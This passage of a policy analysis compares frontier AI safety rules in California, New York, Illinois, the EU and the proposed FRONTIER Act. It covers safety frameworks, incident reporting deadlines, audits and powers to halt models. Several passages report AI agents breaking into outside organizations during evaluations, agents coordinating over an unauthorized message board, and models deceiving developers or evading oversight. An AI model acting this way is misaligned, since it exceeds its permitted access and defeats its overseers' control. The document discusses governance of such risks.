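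The model reports follow the same pattern. In California and New York, every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report lists the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, supported languages, output types and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use, none of which has much to do with catastrophe. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in the system card or model card it would publish anyway. In the EU, the detailed report on a model's risks goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary under the same condition that applies to the framework.

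The federal bill would require the risk information from every frontier developer. However, it refers to assessments conducted under the developer's framework, which only large developers must have. A smaller developer without a framework could comply by stating that it has no such information. The bill would also require some of the information in a machine-readable format, so that outsiders can check claims about models more easily.

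Both state laws let a developer redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. It does not have to send that text to the state, so unless officials obtain it another way, they see the same redacted framework as the public.

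Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act also lets developers redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms", a phrase that could cover many of the mitigations a reader would most want to know about. But it requires developers to send an unredacted copy to the Commerce Department, so the public might learn less than under SB 53, while the regulator would learn more.

Reports of critical safety incidents are confidential in all the American texts, as are the summaries of risks from internal use. California will publish anonymized incident totals once a year.

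The rules against misleading the public also vary. California and New York forbid all frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models, and forbid large frontier developers to mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The state rules cover interviews and advertisements as well as formal reports. The federal rule would apply only to the model report, and only if the developer knew its statement was inaccurate. If a chief executive falsely told a conference that the company had tested a model for biological risk, the states could act, but this part of the federal bill would not apply.

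New York, Illinois and the federal bill also require large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement, a duty that CSIS's list omits. In New York the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and three points of contact, and the company must renew it every two years. Under the federal bill, companies would have to renew it every year. New York's office will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, and the Commerce Department would do the same under the federal bill. California has no such register or list.

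### Protecting the weights

California's framework has to cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. New York copied the item word for word. The word "unreleased" is slightly ambiguous because a company can release a chatbot without releasing the weights behind it, though those weights presumably still count as unreleased. The federal bill avoids the problem by referring to "nonpublic" weights.

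As with mitigation, American rules require developers to explain their security practices and follow them. The AI Act requires the provider to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Suppose a developer discloses in its framework that any of 200 employees can copy the weights using only a password. If the description is accurate and the developer follows the framework, California's attorney general could object to little beyond the quality of the description. The European AI Office could conclude that the protection was inadequate. The Code also requires signatories to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders.

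A company could therefore comply with some of the texts that CSIS counts as requiring security while leaving its weights easy to steal. Few companies would choose to, since the weights are among their most valuable property. This commercial motive probably does more for security at present than the state laws do. The motive is less reliable against theft by a foreign intelligence service, because the harm could fall mostly on people other than the company.

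### Employees who report a danger

Whistleblower protection is the least uniform of the duties that CSIS calls common. California has the most detailed American rules. A frontier developer of any size may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting information that the employee has reasonable cause to believe shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's own manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, but not to journalists.

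A large developer must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. It has to update the employee on its investigation every month, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except those the employee has accused.

The burden of proof favours the employee. Suppose a company dismisses a safety researcher a month after she writes to the attorney general. She has to show that her report was probably one factor in the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

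The weakness of these rules is that they cover few people. A covered employee must be responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, so an accountant who discovers that the company cancelled its safety tests to save money is not covered. California's general whistleblower law may still protect him if he reports a violation, but perhaps not if he reports a danger that breaks no rule. Gluck's summary mentions contractors, but the definition refers only to employees. The vetoed SB 1047 did include contractors. Omitting them is significant if a developer hires outside testers to look for dangerous capabilities.

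New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules. According to CSIS, an early version did, but legislators removed them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has none either. That bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside checks and incident reporting. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since the bill doesn't mention employees.

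Illinois and Connecticut both protect whistleblowers. According to Brennen, that protection is the only frontier provision left in Connecticut's SB 5. An employee in Connecticut can report a danger, but cannot report a breach of the company's safety framework as a violation of state law, because state law does not require a framework.

The EU relies mainly on its general whistleblowing directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act and covers contractors as well as employees. The Code adds little, since it lists measures such as telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy only as examples of a healthy risk culture. CSIS considers the directive already quite strict. But the directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, while California also protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

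### The three tests applied

The table applies the three tests of agreement to the laws of California, New York and Illinois, the EU's rules (the AI Act and the Code), and the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Duty | Same subject | Same duty | Same level of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and follow a framework | Yes | Yes, for large developers and for signatories of the Code | No |
| Assess risk | Yes | Partly; direct in the EU, through the framework in the US | No |
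| Reduce risk | Yes | Partly, for the same reason | No; the EU and the federal bill require acceptable risk but define it differently |
| Publish the framework | Yes | In the US only; the Code requires at most a summary | Not applicable |
| Report on each model | Yes | Similar in California, New York and the federal bill; mainly to the regulator in the EU | Not applicable |
| Protect the weights | Yes | Partly; explain and follow a practice in the US, ensure adequate protection in the EU | No |
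| Protect whistleblowers | No; New York and the federal bill have no rules | No | Not applicable |

Only one of CSIS's four duties, writing and following a framework, clearly passes the duty test in all five rules. This duty has practical effect because a company that has published a framework can face consequences for ignoring it. But the frameworks may share little beyond their headings.

A looser reading of the duty test would also count assessment and mitigation, since a company that writes an honest framework will do both. CSIS seems to read the texts this way, and this reading fairly describes what the laws lead to in practice for the largest developers. It is less accurate for a company that wants to do as little as possible, which is the kind of company a law is most needed for.

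### One document for all the rules

A company can write one framework, rather than several, that meets the most demanding rule on each point. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard, and KPMG suggests that the state requirements could become a de facto national standard if Congress does not act.

Suppose Congress passes the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the state laws remain in force, and a very large developer sells its models in all three states and the EU. The developer's framework would need to contain roughly the following.

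| Part of the framework | What it would have to cover | Strictest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Every model above 10^25 operations, and any the European Commission designates | EU |
| Risks | The Code's four named risks, other systemic risks, and catastrophic risk as the US laws define it | EU, with the US definition added |
| Standards | How the company uses national, international and industry standards | US states |
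| Thresholds | Measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not reached | EU Code |
| Mitigations | The safeguards for each tier, and why they make the risk acceptable | EU Code and FRONTIER Act |
| Decisions | A review before release and before any internal use, even if it is not extensive | FRONTIER Act |
| Internal use | The risk that a model gets around the company's oversight | California and New York |
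| Weights | Adequate protection against named kinds of attacker, including insiders | EU |
| Incidents | A procedure fast enough for the shortest reporting deadline | Varies with the incident |
| Outside checks | A yearly compliance audit and regular assessment of whether the safeguards are adequate | FRONTIER Act |
| Staff | An anonymous channel, with monthly updates to the person reporting | California |
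| Changes | A yearly review, and publication of material changes with reasons within 30 days | US texts |

New York's rules would set the level of detail throughout. The company would need a full version for the AI Office and the Commerce Department and a redacted version for the public, with an explanation of each redaction. Keeping the records for ten years, the EU's period according to CSIS, would be safest. Each new model would also need its own report, partly in machine-readable form.

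None of these requirements obviously contradicts another, so the company could write the document, but its lawyers might not let it. California and New York can penalize a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework. If the company includes its European promises about election manipulation and then breaks one, a state attorney general might try to penalize it for neglecting a risk that state law doesn't cover. The company would reply that the statutes define a framework as concerning only catastrophic risk. To avoid the argument, it might move the European material into an annex and declare that the annex is not part of its framework under state law. It would then have two documents again, though they would share most of their text.

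## Incident reporting and its differing triggers and deadlines

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws that require developers to tell a public authority when something goes badly wrong with a frontier model, and the FRONTIER Act would require this nationwide. These duties are easier to compare than the duties to write a framework, because each specifies a triggering event, a recipient and usually a deadline. If they were a single duty, the same incident would lead to roughly the same report everywhere.

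### What counts as an incident

SB 53, officially the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
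- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

New York and Illinois copied all four items. A single injury, even a minor one, is enough to make theft of weights or loss of control reportable, so a reportable incident can be much smaller than a catastrophe. Property damage alone is not enough. SB 53's whistleblower chapter also covers theft of weights that damages property, but this does not widen the company's duty to report.

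It is unclear how much harm the item on catastrophic risk requires. In the earlier example of the sabotaged water supply, where 40 people die, the developer could argue that the toll was too low for a catastrophic risk to have materialized. The attorney general could reply that the risk was the attack itself, which did happen. The item on loss of control might not cover the attack either if the model did what its user wanted.

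Only the item on deception requires no harm. It is still narrow, because the model must deceive its own developer. A model that deceives an outside company while its developer watches does not qualify.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act drops the words about death and injury from the items on weights and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, points out that three of the four triggers then require no harm. The Commerce Department could therefore learn of a theft in time to prevent an attack. But the bill has no exception for trivial cases. An employee who opens a file of weights without permission has arguably gained "unauthorized access", and the company would have to report it.

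The EU's term is "serious incident". The AI Act defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

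This definition includes discrimination and pollution, which the American one leaves out, but doesn't mention deception. The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that a theft that has not yet harmed anyone is not a serious incident under the act.

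### Who must hear, and how soon

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | The clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days | discovers the incident |
| New York | Critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
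| Illinois | Critical safety incident | State emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| FRONTIER Act | Critical safety incident, with no injury needed for theft or loss of control | Commerce Department | 72 hours | learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office | 2 days | becomes aware of its model's known or suspected involvement |
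| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | 5 days | same |
| EU Code | Death | AI Office | 10 days | same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | AI Office | 15 days | same |

The Illinois statute sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, though some summaries give it the same 15 days as California. It sets no later start date for the reporting duty, so the duty seems to apply as soon as the law takes effect in January 2027.

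For the EU, ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) confirms that reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger the two-day deadline. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes the two-day and five-day deadlines to the AI Act itself. This is misleading because the act requires only a report "without undue delay" for general-purpose models. The act's fixed deadlines are in Article 73, and draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains that this article covers high-risk systems, while a separate article covers models with systemic risk. A developer of such a model that has not signed the Code therefore has no fixed reporting deadline.

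Governor Hochul proposed giving companies 15 days to report incidents, as California does, and wanted them to report only incidents that had definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators persuaded her to accept a 72-hour deadline and a "reasonable belief" standard. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the deadline among the act's marked departures from California's law.

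The change in the standard may matter more than the change in the deadline. An investigation into a cyberattack can take weeks, and a California developer could argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until the investigation confirms one. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) leaves a smaller loophole. Its 72 hours run from a determination "or" a reasonable belief, so a company might claim that it can choose the later date. Illinois removed this doubt by leaving out the determination.

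All four American texts also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The state laws require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority, while the federal bill specifies a law enforcement agency.

The states' 24-hour rule has a large gap because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft of weights becomes one only after somebody gets hurt. If a company learned that a thief planned to attack a hospital the next day with its stolen model, the rule would not require it to warn anyone. The 24 hours also start when the developer "discovers" the danger, even in the texts where a reasonable belief starts the 72-hour deadline, so the more urgent duty can begin later than the less urgent one.

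The federal version's 72-hour rule applies "except as provided in" the 24-hour rule, so a developer that reported an incident to the police under the 24-hour rule could claim it didn't have to report it to the Commerce Department. The sponsors probably meant the 24-hour report to be in addition to the 72-hour one.

The federal bill's daily penalties could add up to $10 million for a report ten days late, compared with up to $1 million in California if the state treats the delay as one violation.

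Federal legislators have not settled on 72 hours either. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that an earlier federal draft allowed 15 days. In June, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas proposed a separate House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The bill would set a deadline of seven days after discovery and require the Commerce Department to inform Congress of the gravest threats within 48 hours, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS. Reportable incidents include a model's attempts to evade human oversight.

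### What a report contains

A report to Cal OES must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to explain the cause or what it has done since. It may file an amended report if it learns more.

The Code requires more. Signatories have to describe the chain of events and their response, send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex (2025). New York could move closer to the European approach without another statute, because *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* lets its new office require more information after an incident (Public.Law, 2026).

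A company may delay reporting if it fears the report will become evidence against it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's position is that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the firm doubts whether this will hold in practice. SB 53 contains no such assurance, and Cal OES can pass the reports to other state agencies and the federal government.

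### A stolen model and a failed hospital system

Suppose all these rules are in force, and a large developer that has signed the Code sells its model in every jurisdiction they cover. On day 0, a thief copies the model's weights, and the company's security team notices at once. Nobody is hurt until day 7, when a hospital's computer system fails and a patient dies because doctors cannot see her records. The hospital restores the system two days later.

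On day 9, investigators show the company evidence that the thief used its model to attack the hospital. The company now reasonably believes that the theft led to the death, but its own investigation does not confirm this until day 20. Police have arrested the thief and recovered every copy of the weights, so no further danger is imminent.

| Rule | Report on the theft alone | Report after the death |
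|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Day 3, to the Commerce Department | An amendment to the first report, "as necessary" |
| EU Code | Day 5, to the AI Office | Day 19, to the AI Office; day 11 if the disruption was irreversible |
| New York | None | Day 12, to the office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | None | Day 12, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general |
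| California | None | Day 24 or day 35, to Cal OES |

California has two dates because the company may have "discovered" the incident on either day 9 or day 20. If day 20 counts, Cal OES could learn of the theft 32 days after the Commerce Department.

The difference in triggers matters more than the difference in deadlines. For the first week, when a warning might have helped hospitals prepare, no state law would require a report. Shortening California's deadline to 72 hours would not change that, because the 72 hours would still not begin until someone was hurt. If the attack had cost the hospital $50 million but injured nobody, none of the three state laws would ever require a report of the theft or the attack, though the FRONTIER Act and the Code would still require a report of the theft.

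The company could also dispute whether the theft "resulted in" the death. It might argue that the hospital had failed to fix a known weakness, or that the thief could have used another model. The state laws do not define how close the connection must be.

If the thief were still free on day 9 and threatening other hospitals, the 24-hour rule would also require the company to alert the police or another suitable authority by day 10, or by day 21 if it could wait for its own investigation. The federal rule could apply as early as day 1, because the theft alone would be a critical safety incident, but only if the company had discovered an imminent danger to life by then.

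A federal law might reduce the number of separate reports. Each of the three state laws has a procedure for accepting compliance with a designated federal reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities receive it, and Illinois would also require the federal rule to include equivalent independent audits.

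### The incidents of 2026

Only California's law and the EU's rules were in force when the best-known incidents of 2026 occurred. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI dates the attack to July 11–13 and says it found on July 20 that its own agents were the likely attackers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board.

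The incident caused no known injuries and showed no sign of damage on a catastrophic scale, so California could have required a report only under the item on deception. The exception for evaluations might not have applied, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. Using an unsanctioned message board may well have subverted OpenAI's controls. But the item covers only incidents that also involve deceptive techniques against the developer and a materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could have disputed both. If the incident qualified and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the report was due on August 4.

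The EU Code is clearer. A cyberattack on another company can be a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, so OpenAI, which has signed it, would have had until July 25 to tell the AI Office. This assumes that the Code covered the models involved, which is less certain for any that OpenAI had not released. Under the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced on July 23, the attack would probably have counted as loss of control, and the report would have been due that same day.

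Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, in incidents dating back to April. California seems less likely to have required a report, because a model that attacks a real target after its developer sets up the test wrongly has not necessarily deceived anyone. It is also debatable whether the developer lost control of the model or pointed it at the wrong target, so even the FRONTIER Act might not have covered every case. The Code's five-day rule could have applied to each breach from the day Anthropic became aware of it, which may have been well before the public disclosure.

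In the third case, which crossed a border, the developer learned in August of access to a Medicare portal and reported it to Australia in September. That report could have met a 15-day deadline only if the developer learned of the access on or after August 17, and a 72-hour deadline only if it learned on or after August 29. But in California, access without an injury is a critical safety incident only if the model also deceived its developer. Even if this access had qualified, SB 53 would have required a report to Cal OES, not to Australia. None of the rules compared here expressly requires a developer to warn an organization whose systems its model has broken into, though data-breach laws may.

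It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported any of these incidents to Cal OES or the AI Office. The companies' public disclosures do not settle the question, because official reports are confidential. The AI Act also binds the AI Office to confidentiality. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports, but it lists no incidents. Someone at Hugging Face could have filed a report, although Cal OES is required to review only developers' reports.

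Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first summary is due a year later, and Illinois's is due by January 1, 2029. The laws cover so few companies that an agency may have to omit most details to keep readers from identifying the companies involved.

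## Audits, acceptable risk and the power to stop a model

The frontier rules differ even more on how to prevent incidents than on how to report them, including whether outsiders check a developer's work, how much risk is acceptable and who can order a developer to stop.

### What an outside check examines

People use "audit" for several different jobs. The developer in the earlier example promises to withhold any model that answers more than 80% of its 500 pathogen questions correctly. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks that the developer asked the questions and acted on the answers. In an adequacy assessment, the outsider considers whether the questions and the 80% limit are good enough to prevent a disaster. In an outside test, the outsider gets access to the model and tries to get dangerous help from it.

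A developer can pass a compliance audit and still fail an outside test of its model. If the developer set its limit for acceptable risk at 99%, a compliance auditor would have no objection as long as the developer stayed within that limit. An outside tester might discover that the model is dangerous, but wouldn't learn whether the developer will test its next model properly.

Illinois will require a yearly compliance audit from January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the act's obligations generally, but the Illinois General Assembly's text limits it to one section, which deals mainly with the framework, model reports and public statements. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported incidents within 72 hours or respected whistleblowers' rights.

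The act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. State officials can ask for the report, but the act entitles them only to a redacted version. If a developer removes the details of a serious finding on security grounds, the attorney general has no express right to read them.

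The FRONTIER Act would require almost the same yearly audit of large developers. Very large developers would also need an adequacy assessment by an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a license, the organization would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. Under the July text from the U.S. House, it would report to the developer and the department at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not hold back a bad report. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the organization would have another seven to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.

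The EU Code puts more weight on testing the model. Signatories must test it themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least about as safe as another that has already gone through the full process, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and could not find one. The company reviews its own framework for compliance and adequacy every year and gives the results to the AI Office.

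California's SB 53 requires none of these checks, but it does require developers to disclose any outside assessment. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit as a move beyond self-reported compliance.

Two other California laws of 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern AI auditors and certifiers. As drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and follow rules on independence. Neither draft would have required a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

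### Federal testing and the White House Accord

The federal government already tests some models without a statute. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, announced voluntary agreements that give it access to several leading developers' models before release, according to the consultancy EY. President Trump's executive order of June 2 made this a general policy. Under the order, the government seeks about a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). EY says the administration had shelved a draft after White House officials and companies raised concerns about innovation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the final order an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

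A month is probably enough to run existing tests for hacking or biological knowledge, but not to design new ones for an unexpected ability. The larger problem is that the framework behind the order is confidential. In September a coalition of advocates urged the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until he does, outsiders can't tell what the government looks for or what it does when a model's test results are worrying.

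Later that month, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company commits to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole process.

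The outside auditor has to assess whether the company's safeguards work as intended. This requires more than checking paperwork, but the company decides what the safeguards are meant to do. If a filter is meant to block only questions about anthrax, it works as intended even if the model will explain smallpox. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. The auditor's report goes to the board committee.

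Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting and did not sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". That description is fair about enforcement, but the accord does commit Google, Meta and xAI to an outside check that California's law does not require of them. The accord also allows that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

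| Rule | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment | Outside test of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | No | No | Optional, with disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2028 | No | Optional, with disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly, for large developers | At least every six months, for very large developers | Depends on the verifier's methods |
| EU Code | By the company itself | By the company itself, with review by the AI Office | Yes, with two exceptions |
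| Federal agreements of 2026 | No | No | Yes, by the government, if the company agrees |
| White House Accord | Voluntary check that safeguards work as intended | No | Optional |

### Whether audits should be mandatory

The usual argument for mandatory audits is that companies should not evaluate themselves. A developer that has spent a year and a great deal of money on a model has a strong incentive to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably. Audits would also make existing duties easier to enforce. California's attorney general can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, but without an auditor, finding out about the violation depends on a whistleblower, a leak or the company's own reports.

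Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as an attempt to "trust but verify". Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies are supposed to verify their claims. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The law is much more specific about risk management and disclosure by companies than about verification by public bodies.

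Third-party auditing has unusually wide support. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, named it as a measure that both large developers and safety advocates already favour. The two groups may favour different kinds of audit, however. A compliance audit places little burden on a careful company and can never show that its promises were too weak. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the revised FRONTIER Act would add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

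Opponents of mandatory audits can point to a shortage of qualified auditors and the lack of a settled method. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but nobody has written an equivalent for frontier models. Other rules seem to allow for a shortage of auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the Commerce Department had licensed one with room for a client. The department would also have 180 days to write the licensing rules, so if it took the full period, the first assessments would be at least 18 months away. Congress would get a yearly report on whether enough verifiers exist. The EU Code makes an exception for companies that can't find an evaluator.

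Independence is hard to secure in such a small field. Of the 18 people listed as writers of or advisers to the report by Singer and colleagues, one has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI. Most of the 18 are policy specialists rather than auditors, but frontier developers also want to hire the people who can judge a frontier model's safety.

The shortage is a weaker objection to compliance audits. If Brookings is right that only five to eight companies fall under California's law, Illinois needs about that many audits a year, and checking whether a company kept its promises is fairly similar to ordinary auditing. Judging whether those promises are adequate is much harder, because no one has established which test results predict a catastrophe. A confident but wrong verdict could create the false sense of security that Newsom warned about in his veto of SB 1047.

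Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and campaigns for the idea of licensed verifiers, accepts that the technology is hard to measure and moves faster than legislation. It sees this as a reason to license competing verifiers, let them improve their methods, and revoke the license of any whose work "does not hold up in the field".

There are two problems with this answer. Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, so competition could reward leniency. Credit-rating agencies were in much the same position before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies to rate them. Catastrophes are also rare, so a verifier whose carelessness led to a 1% chance of disaster each year could easily stay in business for decades before one happened.

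The bill deals with part of this. The Commerce Department could order a second assessment to check whether it matched the first, and it could revoke a verifier's license before any disaster if the models the verifier had approved were not safe enough. But a verifier could not be sued over a catastrophe unless its willful misconduct killed or seriously injured someone, so its main risk would be losing its license. On the present evidence, a legislature could require compliance audits now without much risk. Adequacy assessments would be more valuable, but the methods they depend on still need a good deal of work.

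### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under SB 53, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, because it sets its own thresholds and mitigations. If a developer announced that it would accept a 5% chance of a catastrophe, the attorney general would have no legal limit on risk to enforce against it. Illinois and New York also leave this decision to the developer.

New York nearly took a different approach. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Even if a company had followed its own safety plan perfectly, the attorney general could have sued it on the ground that the model was too dangerous to release. A court would then have decided what risk was unreasonable, as courts do in negligence cases. SB 1047 contained a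 similar prohibition.

The March 2026 amendment removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law, which has no such ban. Developers gained certainty, because they can more easily tell whether they have followed a published document than whether a judge will later call a risk unreasonable. But New York can no longer object to the risk itself.

The EU Code lets each signatory company make the first decision about how much risk is acceptable. The company divides each systemic risk into tiers, mostly according to what a model can do, and explains which tiers it considers acceptable and why. It must leave a safety margin, and it may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The AI Office reviews this reasoning and can conclude that the tiers are too lax even if the company respects them.

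The FRONTIER Act's public standard, that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, would be hard to apply. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits, and the worst plausible disaster would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the probability of that disaster is 0.1%, which makes the expected harm $10 billion, but fails if it is 2%, which makes the expected harm $200 billion. Two careful experts could easily differ by that much, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate the odds from.

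The standard also allows a model to be more dangerous if it is more useful. People accept this trade-off for many technologies, including cars, but much of the benefit here would go to the developer and its customers, while a pandemic could harm anyone.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the standard the benchmark for the verifier's assessment, but the bill does not expressly require a developer to meet the standard or make the fixes a verifier recommends. The developer must hire the verifier, give the verifier access and describe what it has done or plans to do. If the verifier replied that the plan was inadequate, the developer would have to send that opinion to the Commerce Department but could keep selling the model. The department might be able to close this gap by regulation, because the bill requires it to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.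 Fathom wants Congress to close the gap in the bill itself by giving the government ways to put pressure on companies early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

### Who can stop a model

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to build in a way to shut it down completely, though the shutdown did not have to reach weights that other people had downloaded. Developers would have had to describe when they would use the shutdown and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a hospital network that relied on the model. The developer would have decided whether to use it.

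None of the three later state laws revived this duty, and none lets an official halt a frontier model because it is dangerous. Illinois forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

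If the secretary serves a provisional order on day 0, the company has until day 10 to ask for a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, so a decision could come as late as day 40. Because the provisional order lapses by day 45, that would leave the secretary only five days to replace it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on fresh findings. Once it is issued, the company could go to a federal court in Washington, but the model would stay suspended unless the court decided otherwise. Before a final order, the courts could hear only constitutional claims.

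The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This definition is broad because the bill already defines a catastrophic risk as a chance of harm, and a chance that exists today is present even if the harm is ten years away. A secretary could use that reading to suspend almost any model with a foreseeable and material risk, though a court might well give more weight to the word "imminent".

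An order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped them, but usually not a stranger running a downloaded copy. An order works only if the developer can comply, and the bill, unlike SB 1047, does not require the developer to prepare for that.

These orders would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. This would protect developers from improvised bans but leave the government with a single, rather demanding procedure. Such a power also has support outside Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, called in November for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

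The EU already has a comparable power. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and require providers to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or require the provider to withdraw or recall it. The Commission doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is imminent. However, its power may not extend to a model that a company uses only in its own American offices, while the FRONTIER Act would cover such a model.

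### What a breach could cost

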